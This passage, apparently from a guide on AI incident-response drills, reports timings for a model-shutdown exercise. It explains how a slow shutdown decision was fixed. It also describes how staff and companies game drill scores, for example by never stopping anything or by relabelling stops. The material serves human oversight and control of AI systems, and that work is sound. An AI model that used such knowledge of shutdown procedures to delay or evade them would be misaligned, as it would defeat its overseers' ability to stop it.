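| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the first alert | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
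| Pausing the first run, from the alert | 30 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Escalating the model shutdown, from the 03:00 call to the first attempt to reach the executive | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Deciding on the model shutdown | 2 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Making the model shutdown take effect | 15 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Key facts the new commander stated unaided at 06:30 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
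| Decisions with a named owner | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| False stops | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The model shutdown took 5 hours and 5 minutes from the observer's call, and the decision took up three-quarters of that time. A faster shutdown tool could have saved at most 55 minutes. If the night commander had acted when authority passed to him, the company would have saved 1 hour and 50 minutes.

Retraining the commander on the rule he apparently forgot would not help the next commander. In the debrief, the company finds that the two-hour limit was meant to give an executive time to weigh a decision, and makes little sense when nobody answers. The company reduces it to 15 minutes for unanswered calls, and the paging tool now alerts the commander when he has the authority to decide. The handover note gets a new line for each open decision, stating who may make it and from what time. An engineer begins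 checking the register of model copies every week against the machines using computing power.

Each change has a named owner and a date. The company makes no changes in response to the single false stop, because two harmless alerts are too few to establish a rate, but it adds the result to those from other drills. Three weeks later, on a Sunday, the director repeats only the unanswered call, and the commander on duty orders the shutdown after 17 minutes.

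### How teams game the scores

People whose bonuses or reputations depend on these numbers will find ways to improve them without improving the response. Some will acknowledge a page at once and act on it much later, so the observer should also record the time of the first useful action. A manager can put her name on every decision in the log, including ones she heard about the next day. An outgoing lead who has seen the list of ten key facts will coach his successor on only those, so the list has to be new and secret each time.

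The false-stop rate is particularly easy to manipulate. A team can reduce it to zero by never stopping anything, so managers should only read it alongside the results for dangerous alerts. Staff may also lower it by recording a stop as "scheduled maintenance". The simplest protection is to keep drill scores out of individual performance reviews, although managers who have seen the scores will find it hard to forget who was slow.

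The company can also game its own tests by choosing easy scenarios and convenient dates. An outside observer can choose the scenarios and dates instead, time the response using system records, and report the results directly to the board. The observer can also ask a vice-president why nobody phoned the other company, which a junior employee might not want to do.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will independently assess the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest and publication. A company could extend a similar arrangement to its incident response drills.

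An outside observer who depends on the company for her next contract may soften her report, and one who doesn't know the systems can fail to notice that a shutdown only appeared to work. If staff see an observer arrive at the office late at night, they will also realize that a drill is about to start, so she should watch from somewhere else.
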